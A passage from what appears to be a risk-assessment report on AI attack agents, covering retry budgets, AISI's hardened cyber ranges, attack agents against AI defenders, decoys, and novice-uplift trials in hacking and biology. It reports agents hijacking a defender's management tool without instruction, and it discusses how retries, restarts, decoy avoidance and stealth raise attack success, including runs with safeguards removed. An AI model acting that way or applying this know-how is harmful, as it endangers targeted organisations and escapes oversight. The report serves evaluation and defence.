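McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. The gain was only 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and 3 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, because many of those tasks need a long run for an agent to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with short runs. An assessor who allows many short attempts can therefore still underestimate a model that needs a single long attempt.

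Agents eventually gain more from starting again than from continuing the same run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo, the rating scale from chess. The best of ten independent attempts beats a separate attempt of the same kind ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. A tenfold increase in independent attempts always adds 400 points. By the largest budgets, each system was gaining less than that from continuing the same run. An attacker at that point would do better to start again, but can do so freely only if the target can be reset.

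### Newer models use large budgets better

Across most of the benchmarks, newer models did better at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its success at the largest budget was 0.94, where 1 would mean every newer model beat every older one. On every benchmark tested for this except HealthBench, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks they were capable of on each run. Poor reliability on a given task therefore protects only temporarily, although AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

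A low token budget can make a strong model look unreliable, especially on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the collection takes a person 12 hours. Even so, the lower limit caused much of the apparent unreliability on long tasks.

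Larger budgets are cheap for a single attacker. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs in March cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If an attacker's runs cost $10 and succeeded 6% of the time, each success would cost about $170 in computing. Each further gain costs more, because success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI and Irregular found that the average cost of a success falls at first as the token limit rises, then climbs as more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

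Testers still often set tight limits. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six strong models on 240 security puzzles, stopping any attempt that reached $3 and counting it as a failure. This limit may be sensible for comparing models, but the results give little evidence of what an attacker willing to spend $10 could do.

More spending does not help equally with all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the money and tokens spent, but the most expensive runs were not always the best on a set of defensive investigations. This is a reason not to assume that defenders will gain as much as attackers from the same spending, though one defensive benchmark is too little evidence to conclude that larger budgets favour attackers in general.

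### Two meanings of "stateful"

Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it remembers earlier attempts and the attacker can't undo them. McFadyen and colleagues use the word differently, for a benchmark whose working environment persists within a run. If the agent creates a file or installs a program, it is still there at the next step, but every new run starts with a clean environment.

All the cyber tests in the AISI study are stateful by McFadyen and colleagues' definition but non-stateful by Wei and colleagues', because the tester can reset every one of them. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate runs helped least on stateful benchmarks. An assessor who read that finding with Wei and colleagues' definition could be badly misled into thinking that retries achieve little against live targets where failed attempts have lasting effects. The AISI study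 did not test such targets.

### What failed attempts would cost

These experiments give good reason to think that scores from a single try or a small budget understate what a persistent attacker can do to a target they can copy. They do not show how much of the advantage of persistence remains when someone might notice the failed attempts, because failures in these experiments used computing time but had no other consequences.

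In Wei and colleagues' repeated attempts at the InterCode test puzzles, ten attempts solve 81% of the puzzles when there is no chance of being stopped. Based on their counts, the figure would be 71% if each failed attempt had a one-in-five chance of leading a defender to end the attack for good, and everything else stayed the same. With a one-in-two chance, it would be 64%, only 6 percentage points better than a single attempt.

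This calculation assumes its stopping rates and ignores defenders who catch an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. It also treats every failure as equally noticeable, although an agent that gives up quietly is much harder to spot than one that tries thousands of passwords. Replacing the assumptions with measurements would require a target that monitors the agent and responds.

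## Tests on simulated networks, with and without defences

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people practise or test attacks. In early 2026, AISI's ranges had nobody watching the agent and no software to block it. By December, testers had run agents against ranges with hardened settings, security software, decoys and AI agents acting as defenders. The strongest models got past most of the fixed protections. There is less evidence about defenders who notice an attack and respond, and it is more mixed.

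### Ranges without defences

Taking over The Last Ones, the company network from AISI's Mythos test, requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

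Those figures imply that the seven unsuccessful runs completed about 18 steps on average. They are failures if only full takeovers count as success, but an intruder more than halfway through a company's network could already do damage. If every step had the same 96.3% chance of success, which corresponds to 3 full takeovers in 10 runs, the unsuccessful runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They got further, which suggests that a few hard steps in the second half caused most of the failures, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

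In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Epoch AI says the name Mythos Preview covers an early internal version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence that the later version is stronger, because with ten runs each, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

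AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, shows the improvement more clearly. It centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 runs. In April, the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was poor evidence that industrial systems were hard for the model.

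In April, AISI warned that its ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". Alarms carried no penalty, so an agent that set off fifty would have scored the same as one that set off none. The results therefore did not show how many of the successful runs would also have succeeded on a network that someone was monitoring.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal, so the agent had to find one they did not know about. The Last Ones was certain to have a solution because its designers had arranged the weaknesses into a path.

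AISI spent five months on the range and worked with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. The reviewers did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

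The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the network's layout and controls, drawing on AISI's technical report. Corporate, management and research systems sit in three separately administered zones. The network has single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for administrators, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted. Endpoint protection software runs automatically, looking for malicious activity on individual computers.

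The agent started on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network but had no log-in details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research zone by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the agent only that objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
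| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended another GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A larger token budget does not explain this result, though larger budgets raised scores in AISI's earlier experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while each Mythos Preview run on the easier range in April could use up to 100 million.

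How the agents worked is a better clue. AISI's report, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes agents that "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

An agent does not need near-perfect reliability at each step if it can learn from a failed step and try something else. All twelve runs on this network succeeded, which means, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate there is at least about 78%.

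But all of these runs attacked the same network, and a model that succeeds every time on one target can fail every time on another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results across many targets. On CyScenarioBench, the company's set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite".

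GPT-6 Astra therefore failed about 40% of the time on complete attack scenarios, even though it never failed a finished run on Zero Energy. Treating the Zero Energy score as a general success rate would overstate how often the model succeeds against a randomly chosen target. An attacker who can choose the target would care more about whether suitable targets exist than about the average success rate.

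### Weighing the caveats

The agents began Zero Energy in a better position than AISI had intended. An error in the range's router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage log-ins, without first breaking into an outward-facing computer. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a "position of assumed compromise".

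The error weakens any claim that the models can break into a hardened network from the internet, but it does much less to weaken the claim that they can take over such a network from inside. An intruder who had tricked an employee would start from a similar position, and perhaps a better one, since the agents had no passwords. Configuration errors also occur in real networks, and this one got past AISI's review. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation and two starting positions for the models, one outside the network and one inside.

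AISI had turned off some standard Windows protections, known as virtualization-based security and including Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard protects log-in secrets in a computer's memory. Intruders often use these secrets to move from one machine to the next. The runs don't show how the agents would have done with Credential Guard on.

The range's software updates also dated from before September, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Real organisations can be similarly slow to update. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told the technology journalist Kantrowitz that two months after notification, organisations have still not fixed half of the flaws on an official American list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

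In other ways the range was simpler than a real company's network. It was small and had no real users, old systems or cloud services, and Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Cloud security tools might have caught the agents, but some of the other missing features could have helped them, because real users make mistakes and old systems often have flaws that nobody will ever fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. For companies with those less secure networks, it would be wrong to discount the test results on the assumption that real networks are harder to attack.

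The goal was also narrow. The run ended once an agent had recovered the password data, so the agent did not have to find valuable files, copy them out or keep its access for weeks, each of which would have given defenders more time. Administrative control would make all of these steps easier, so the test covers a large part of a serious intrusion but stops before most of the harm.

AISI also tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. Safeguards affect who can get an agent to attack, but they don't make the target harder to attack for someone who has bypassed them or has a model without them. An assessor can lower a risk estimate because of safeguards, but should keep that separate from any reduction for poor reliability in the field.

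The agents also had no internet access or human guidance, which made the test harder. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it expects better agent software, larger budgets or a human operator to improve them.

The most important gap is that no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the agent, although endpoint protection ran automatically. Haigh's agency used the results to urge organisations to reassess their defences, but Haigh said the results do not provide "evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", the people who monitor an organisation's systems and deal with attacks.

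### Attack agents against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) did include defenders that responded. It tested attack agents against defence agents on two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran either on the same model or on alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised for security.

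The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and used that time to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and review how services were set up. It then watched alerts and logs, and when it found signs of an intrusion it could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each session lasted about six hours. The attacker won if it spread to three or more machines or gained control of the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts and computers.

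The attackers won all 10 sessions on the company range and took over between 2 and 12 machines each time. On the military range, all 10 sessions ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of the defender model or the attacker's assigned style, which copied one of five known state-linked hacking groups.

The twenty sessions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they took place on only two networks. All the sessions on a given network had the same result, so the layout of the network seems to have mattered more than anything the defender did. The experiment also had no sessions without a defender, so it cannot show how many the attackers would have won without one.

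Earlier work by the same group suggests that the military range was harder to attack. With no defender, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take it over completely, compared with 4 hours for a company range. The attackers in the June experiment had about five and a half hours. The comparison is not exact, because they could have won without taking over the whole network. Still, it is a good reason not to credit the defenders with all 10 results.

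Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of workable approaches and were repeatedly scanning the same systems. This is plausible for an agent that continues the same run, but less persuasive for an attacker who can start a new run or switch to a stronger model, since stuck agents often do better after a restart.

In the earlier work, which tested the same ranges with and without AI defenders, the defenders lowered attackers' success rates by between 0 and 55%. Suppose an attacker succeeds 60% of the time without a defender. A 55% reduction would lower that to 27%, but three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 61%. This assumes that the attacker can return after a failure and that the defender learns nothing from earlier attempts. A competent defender would try to keep the attacker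 from returning and to learn from each attempt.

Defensive software can also help the attacker. In 8 of the 10 company sessions, the attack agent took over the defender's tool for managing computers and used it to send commands across the network. The agents' instructions contained no hint of this. Such tools need broad access to every machine to work, which makes them valuable to an intruder.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security systems and supplied alias2-mini. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which provided the networks. Both companies would benefit if customers saw AI attackers as a serious threat. The attack model was also well behind the Astra models by the end of the year, so the military result is weak evidence about what a similar network could withstand now.

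### Missing information

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested another kind of friction, an intruder's lack of information. They assembled 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers. In the web tasks, an agent had to find and exploit flaws from outside. In the network tasks, it started with access and had to spread through the network.

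The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. When given less specific instructions than most tests provide, agents often missed hidden parts of an application or failed partway through a chain of steps, and their results varied between repeated runs.

Each task came with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent received only an address. At higher levels, it learned which pages of a web application had flaws and of what type, or received a map of the network and the names of specific known flaws. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score doubled to 33.0% on the web tasks and rose to 46.3% on the network tasks. Missing information therefore accounted for a substantial share of the failures, especially on the web tasks. Even with the hints, the agent failed on two-thirds of the web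 flaws.

Someone who stole internal documents or had worked at the company could supply similar hints. An assessor who treats an attacker's lack of information as a protection is therefore assuming that the attacker has no such help.

The 16.1% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited, not its chance of breaking into an application. An intruder may need only one flaw. The agent exploited about 18 of the 110, or slightly more than one per application on average. These may have been concentrated in a few applications, and some flaws are of little use to an intruder, but a low score here could still mean a worrying number of break-ins.

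Some of the networks had antivirus software or other host defences, and some had honeypots, which are decoy systems that alert defenders when someone accesses them. The agents sometimes altered their attack code and got past the host defences. They also triggered honeypots and left other warning signs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

That judgement concerns GPT-5.5 and models from the same period. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Irregular's scores for complete attack scenarios more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, neither of which Liu and colleagues tested. Their finding about missing information may hold for longer than their scores, but the Astra models succeeded on a network with no known route, which suggests that missing information is becoming less of a barrier too.

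### Decoys

Decoys may be a more durable obstacle, if figures from Horizon3 are right. A typical decoy is a fake password file or a fake key to a cloud account. No legitimate user has a reason to open it, so opening it sets off an alarm. Antani told Kantrowitz that in his company's research, expert human hackers opened such decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92%. When the decoys were well placed, the AI figure rose to 95–100%.

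If those rates apply separately to each decoy, an expert who came across three decoys would have a 25% chance of leaving them all alone, while an AI agent would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000. With decoys in place, an agent would be far more likely to be stopped on any given attempt than a human expert would be. Retries help least when each attempt is likely to be stopped.

Horizon3 sells security products and sponsored the interview, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that decoys and similar defences work against AI. Antani gave the figures without naming the models, describing the human experts' skill or saying how many trials were run. The figures deserve less confidence than a measurement other researchers could check. Liu and colleagues' finding that agents triggered honeypots supports the general point but not the size of the gap.

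The weakness might also be easy to reduce. According to Antani, the models flagged something as a possible decoy about 90% of the time but usually opened it anyway. Since they can often recognise decoys, they may need only different instructions, not new skills, to avoid them. Agents trained or tested on ranges with no penalty for alarms have had little reason to avoid setting them off. Nobody has reported a trial in which the operator told the agent to leave suspected decoys alone, so it is unclear how much of the 92% would remain.

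Antani claims more broadly that the models are "not good at all" in networks that are "actively fighting back". He blames their training on public hacking exercises and their tendency to commit to one path too early. But AI defenders lost 10 times on the company range, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that general. The two findings would be consistent if decoys work much better than the monitoring those defenders used, or if Horizon3's networks had more capable people responding to the alarms.

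### Frictions still without a proper test

The table lists the most demanding test of each friction in these studies. "Overcome" means that agents succeeded despite the friction, though they might not always do so.

| Friction | Most demanding test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened settings and separate zones | Zero Energy | Overcome in every completed run, from inside the network |
| Automated endpoint protection | Zero Energy | Overcome, with nobody acting on alerts |
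| No known route to the goal | Zero Energy | Overcome by both Astra models, never by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AI defenders | Two ranges used by Balassone and colleagues | Overcome on one; the other held, perhaps because of its layout |
| Decoys | Horizon3's research | Held, by the company's own account |
| Breaking in from outside | Web tasks used by Liu and colleagues | Held against most attempts by an older model |
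| Cloud identity and security services | None | Unknown |
| Skilled human response team | None | Unknown |

A human defence team is the largest unknown, because it could affect every stage of an attack. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The attacks' running times give a rough idea of how fast defenders would have to react.

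If a team has the same chance, h, each hour of finding an intruder and permanently removing it, an attack that takes T hours has a (1 − h)^T chance of finishing first. The table applies this formula to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and to the median runs of both models. The values of h are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

| Chance of removal each hour | Fastest run, 5.3 hours | GPT-6.2 Astra median, 15.4 hours | GPT-6 Astra median, 42.6 hours |
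|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A team with a 20% chance of removing an intruder each hour would stop nearly all attacks of typical length, even by an agent that never fails on an undefended network, but a slow team would stop few. If the chance of removal were 5% each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would be four times as likely to succeed as GPT-6 Astra because it is faster, although both models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended range. Human defenders would therefore reduce the danger less as agents get faster, unless the defenders get faster too.

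In practice, the chance of removal would vary with the agent's behaviour. An agent that runs noisy experiments on live systems would attract attention early, while one that does most of its analysis on its own machine would go unnoticed for long periods. AISI's agents had no reason to avoid detection, and an attacker who told them to do so might get slower runs that are also much harder to notice.

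Measuring this would require a range with experienced analysts who do not know when an attack will come, since people who expect one watch more closely than usual. The testers would need to tell the agent to avoid detection, then time how long the analysts take to remove it after the first alert. In April, AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had endpoint protection but nobody to respond to its alerts.

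## Studies of people working with AI on dangerous tasks

AISI's agents took over Zero Energy without human guidance. A real attacker could help an agent by choosing its target, restarting it when it stalls and checking whether its reported successes are real. But a person can also hinder the agent by asking the wrong questions, misreading good advice or giving up. Studies of people working with AI have found both effects, and which effect is larger depends largely on how much of the work the person still has to do.

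### RAND's two cyber studies

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were a mix of novices and people with technical backgrounds. About half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone attempted three attack chains, each a series of puzzles that together make up a complete attack.

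AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

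These results do not rule out a real benefit. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the 95% margin of error on their 18-point gain would be about 22 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people would be even weaker, because the margin of error on the difference between the two gains would be about 30 points.

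AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, also found partial progress. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

Safeguards caused some of the difficulty participants had in RAND's trial. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. As with AISI's tests, an assessor who lowers a risk estimate because AI is unreliable should account for the effect of safeguards separately.

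RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved all of them. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when processes stalled.

| | First study | Second study |
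|---|---|---|
| AI models | Leading models of August 2025, used as chatbots | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, used as agents |
| Who did the work | 157 people, about half of them with AI | The agent, with a person dealing with stalled processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost never solved | All solved |
| Cost of using the models | Not the subject of the trial | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

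### What the reversal does to a discount

An assessor who had only the first study could have argued that high test scores overstated what an unskilled attacker could do, because the best chatbots had barely helped people attack simple targets. That argument no longer held for these challenges by April 2026, when RAND assessed the newer agents. RAND published the first study on 28 May, more than three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the argument was out of date before most assessors could have read the evidence for it.

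The second study used newer models, ran them as agents and did not rely on a novice to carry out their advice. Any of these changes could have caused the reversal. Testing a 2025 model as an agent, or giving novices a 2026 chatbot, would help separate their effects.

The answer affects how assessors should use similar trials. If newer models made the difference, the discount was reasonable in 2025 but no longer is. If running the model as an agent made the difference, the discount was already wrong in 2025 for any attacker who used an agent. Agents of this kind existed then, and Wei and colleagues were testing one. In either case, the first study measured how well people could use a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what an attacker can do by letting an agent work alone.

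The second study did not repeat the trial with novices, so it gives no new figure for uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from AI help. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible because the researchers' instructions required so little knowledge. It also fits a case from June 2026, reported by Fadilpašić (2026) in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, in which an unskilled operator's agents breached 14 companies.

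In both studies, nobody watched for the attack or responded to it. The reversal therefore undermines the case for rating an agent as less dangerous because the attacker lacks skill, but not the case for doing so because the attack might be detected. A novice who can now run a capable agent may still not know how to keep it from being noticed. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and they note that AI may be helping defenders too, which attack-only tests leave out.

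RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Traces of earlier attempts on a target can therefore make later attempts easier, which the simple retry formula does not account for. If an organisation only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next attacker's agent may have less to do.

### What a person adds to an agent

At the start of 2026, experts still expected agents to need help on long attacks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. These weaknesses are serious for an agent working alone, but a person may be able to correct them easily. For example, if an agent loses track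 of its position in a network, its operator could correct it with one sentence.

The Zero Energy results have since made part of this assessment out of date, although AISI told those agents what to attack and what counted as success. Irregular and Wiz, another security company, built ten scenarios to compare agents that had a clear target with agents that had to work more independently. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that agents attacked quickly and cheaply when they had a clear target, but were much less effective when they had to select targets, set priorities and adapt their strategy themselves. An attacker can make up for much of this by choosing the target, which may take minutes, and leaving hours of technical work to the agent.

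A hacking contest gives a larger but less controlled comparison. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares the results of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported the same result in August.

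Hack The Box presents the contest as unusually realistic evidence, but the company did not randomly assign teams to use AI. The AI teams may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with. They also all had human oversight, so the contest cannot show how much the people contributed.

The AI teams were slightly slower on average, but the best of them were several times faster than the best human-only teams. For experts, the main gain was speed. The average covers only teams that succeeded, so it may include weak teams that solved a challenge slowly with AI but would have solved nothing without it. The slower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI slowed weaker teams down.

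### Checking an agent's claims

A person can also make an unreliable agent useful by checking its work. Suppose an agent reports 100 successes but only 20 are real, an error rate that would be unacceptable in most jobs. If each check takes five minutes, one person can check the whole list in about eight hours and find all 20, which works out to 25 minutes of human work per real success.

An attacker who needs only one success can stop much sooner. If they check the reports in random order, they will find the first real one after about five checks on average, or 24 minutes. They have a 90% chance of finding one within 50 minutes.

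The table shows how the result changes when real successes are rarer or checks take longer. It assumes that one person does the checks one at a time and makes no mistakes.

| Real successes in 100 reports | Time per check | Time to check all 100 | Average time to find the first real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 13 minutes |
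| 20 | 1 week | 100 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 1 week | 100 weeks | 50 weeks |

If an agent is wrong 99 times out of 100, finding a correct answer takes only a day of someone's time when each answer can be checked in five minutes, but the agent is nearly useless when each check takes a week, unless the attacker can run many checks at once.

The person also has to tell real successes from false ones. This is easy for a stolen password but harder for a flaw that might be exploitable. Suppose 20 of 100 claimed successes are real, and a novice accepts 80% of the real ones and 40% of the false ones. The novice ends up with 16 real successes and 32 false ones, so checking has raised the share of real ones only from 20% to 33%.

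Checks on a live system can also alert its defenders. If checking each of the 80 false reports has a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and removed, an attacker who checks the whole list has a 55% chance of being stopped before the end. One who stops at the first real success tries about four false reports on average and has only about a 4% chance of being stopped. Supervision therefore offsets unreliability most when the attacker needs only one success and can check for it quickly, or can check on a private copy of the target.

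### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a novice still has to carry out the AI's advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do this. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes. All participants had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

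The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

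The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not enable most novices to complete this work, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

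To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in the trial. This analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one. The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% without AI to about 9% with it.

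AI had a clearer effect on partial progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, which was a significant difference. As in RAND's first trial, the models helped beginners more with starting the work than with finishing it.

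### Why laboratory friction is different

Much of the difficulty in a laboratory is physical. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells without contaminating them is easier to learn by watching. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small laboratory pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They count uplift as real only when AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task, so a correct written answer is not enough.

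Feedback is also slower in biology than in most hacking tasks. Participants in the biology trial waited up to a day for DNA sequencing to show whether they had assembled the right molecule. Cells take days to grow, and if they die, a novice may not know which of several mistakes killed them.

Slow feedback limits how much an attacker can gain from retries. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success. A person who needs a week per attempt can make eight attempts in eight weeks, with a 39% chance of at least one success. Ten copies of a hacking agent, each making one attempt an hour, could make 80 attempts in an eight-hour day, with a 99% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which may not hold for a novice in a laboratory, who might improve with practice or keep making the same mistake.

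Retrying was easier in the trial than it would be for a real attacker. Participants could try each task as often as time allowed, and the researchers supplied the materials, equipment and sequencing. An attacker would have to buy all of these, which might attract attention. The researchers also presented the steps as separate tasks and simplified some of them, so the trial's completion rates may overstate what novices could do alone.

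In other ways the trial may understate the danger. It tested chat help from mid-2025 models, not autonomous agents, and people did all the physical work. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the researchers found no sign that those who used the models more did better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, more experienced users or tools that automate laboratory work could all do better.

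Some of the difficulty participants had in the trial also came from bad advice and may disappear as models improve. For the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. A better model could correct that even if users' manual skills stayed the same. RAND's agents did not need a novice to carry out their instructions. The equivalent in biology would be an agent that controls laboratory equipment, which would need its own trial.

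An attacker may also avoid the hardest laboratory work by choosing a different weapon. Olivia Shoemaker of Frontier Design, a company that tests AI models for chemical and biological risks, argues that scientific performance alone cannot measure real-world danger. *Sandpaper Socks* (Shoemaker, 2025) gives the example of a terrorist group that settles for a less effective chemical or biological agent because it is easier to hide from the authorities. Evidence that novices struggle to make one kind of virus is therefore a reason to lower estimates of the danger from that virus, but little reason to lower them for weapons that are easier to make.

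## Recorded attacks in which people directed AI agents

Hackers, too, can settle for an easier target when an attack fails. Investigators have published accounts of several real attacks in which people used AI agents, and some describe what the attackers did when an agent failed.

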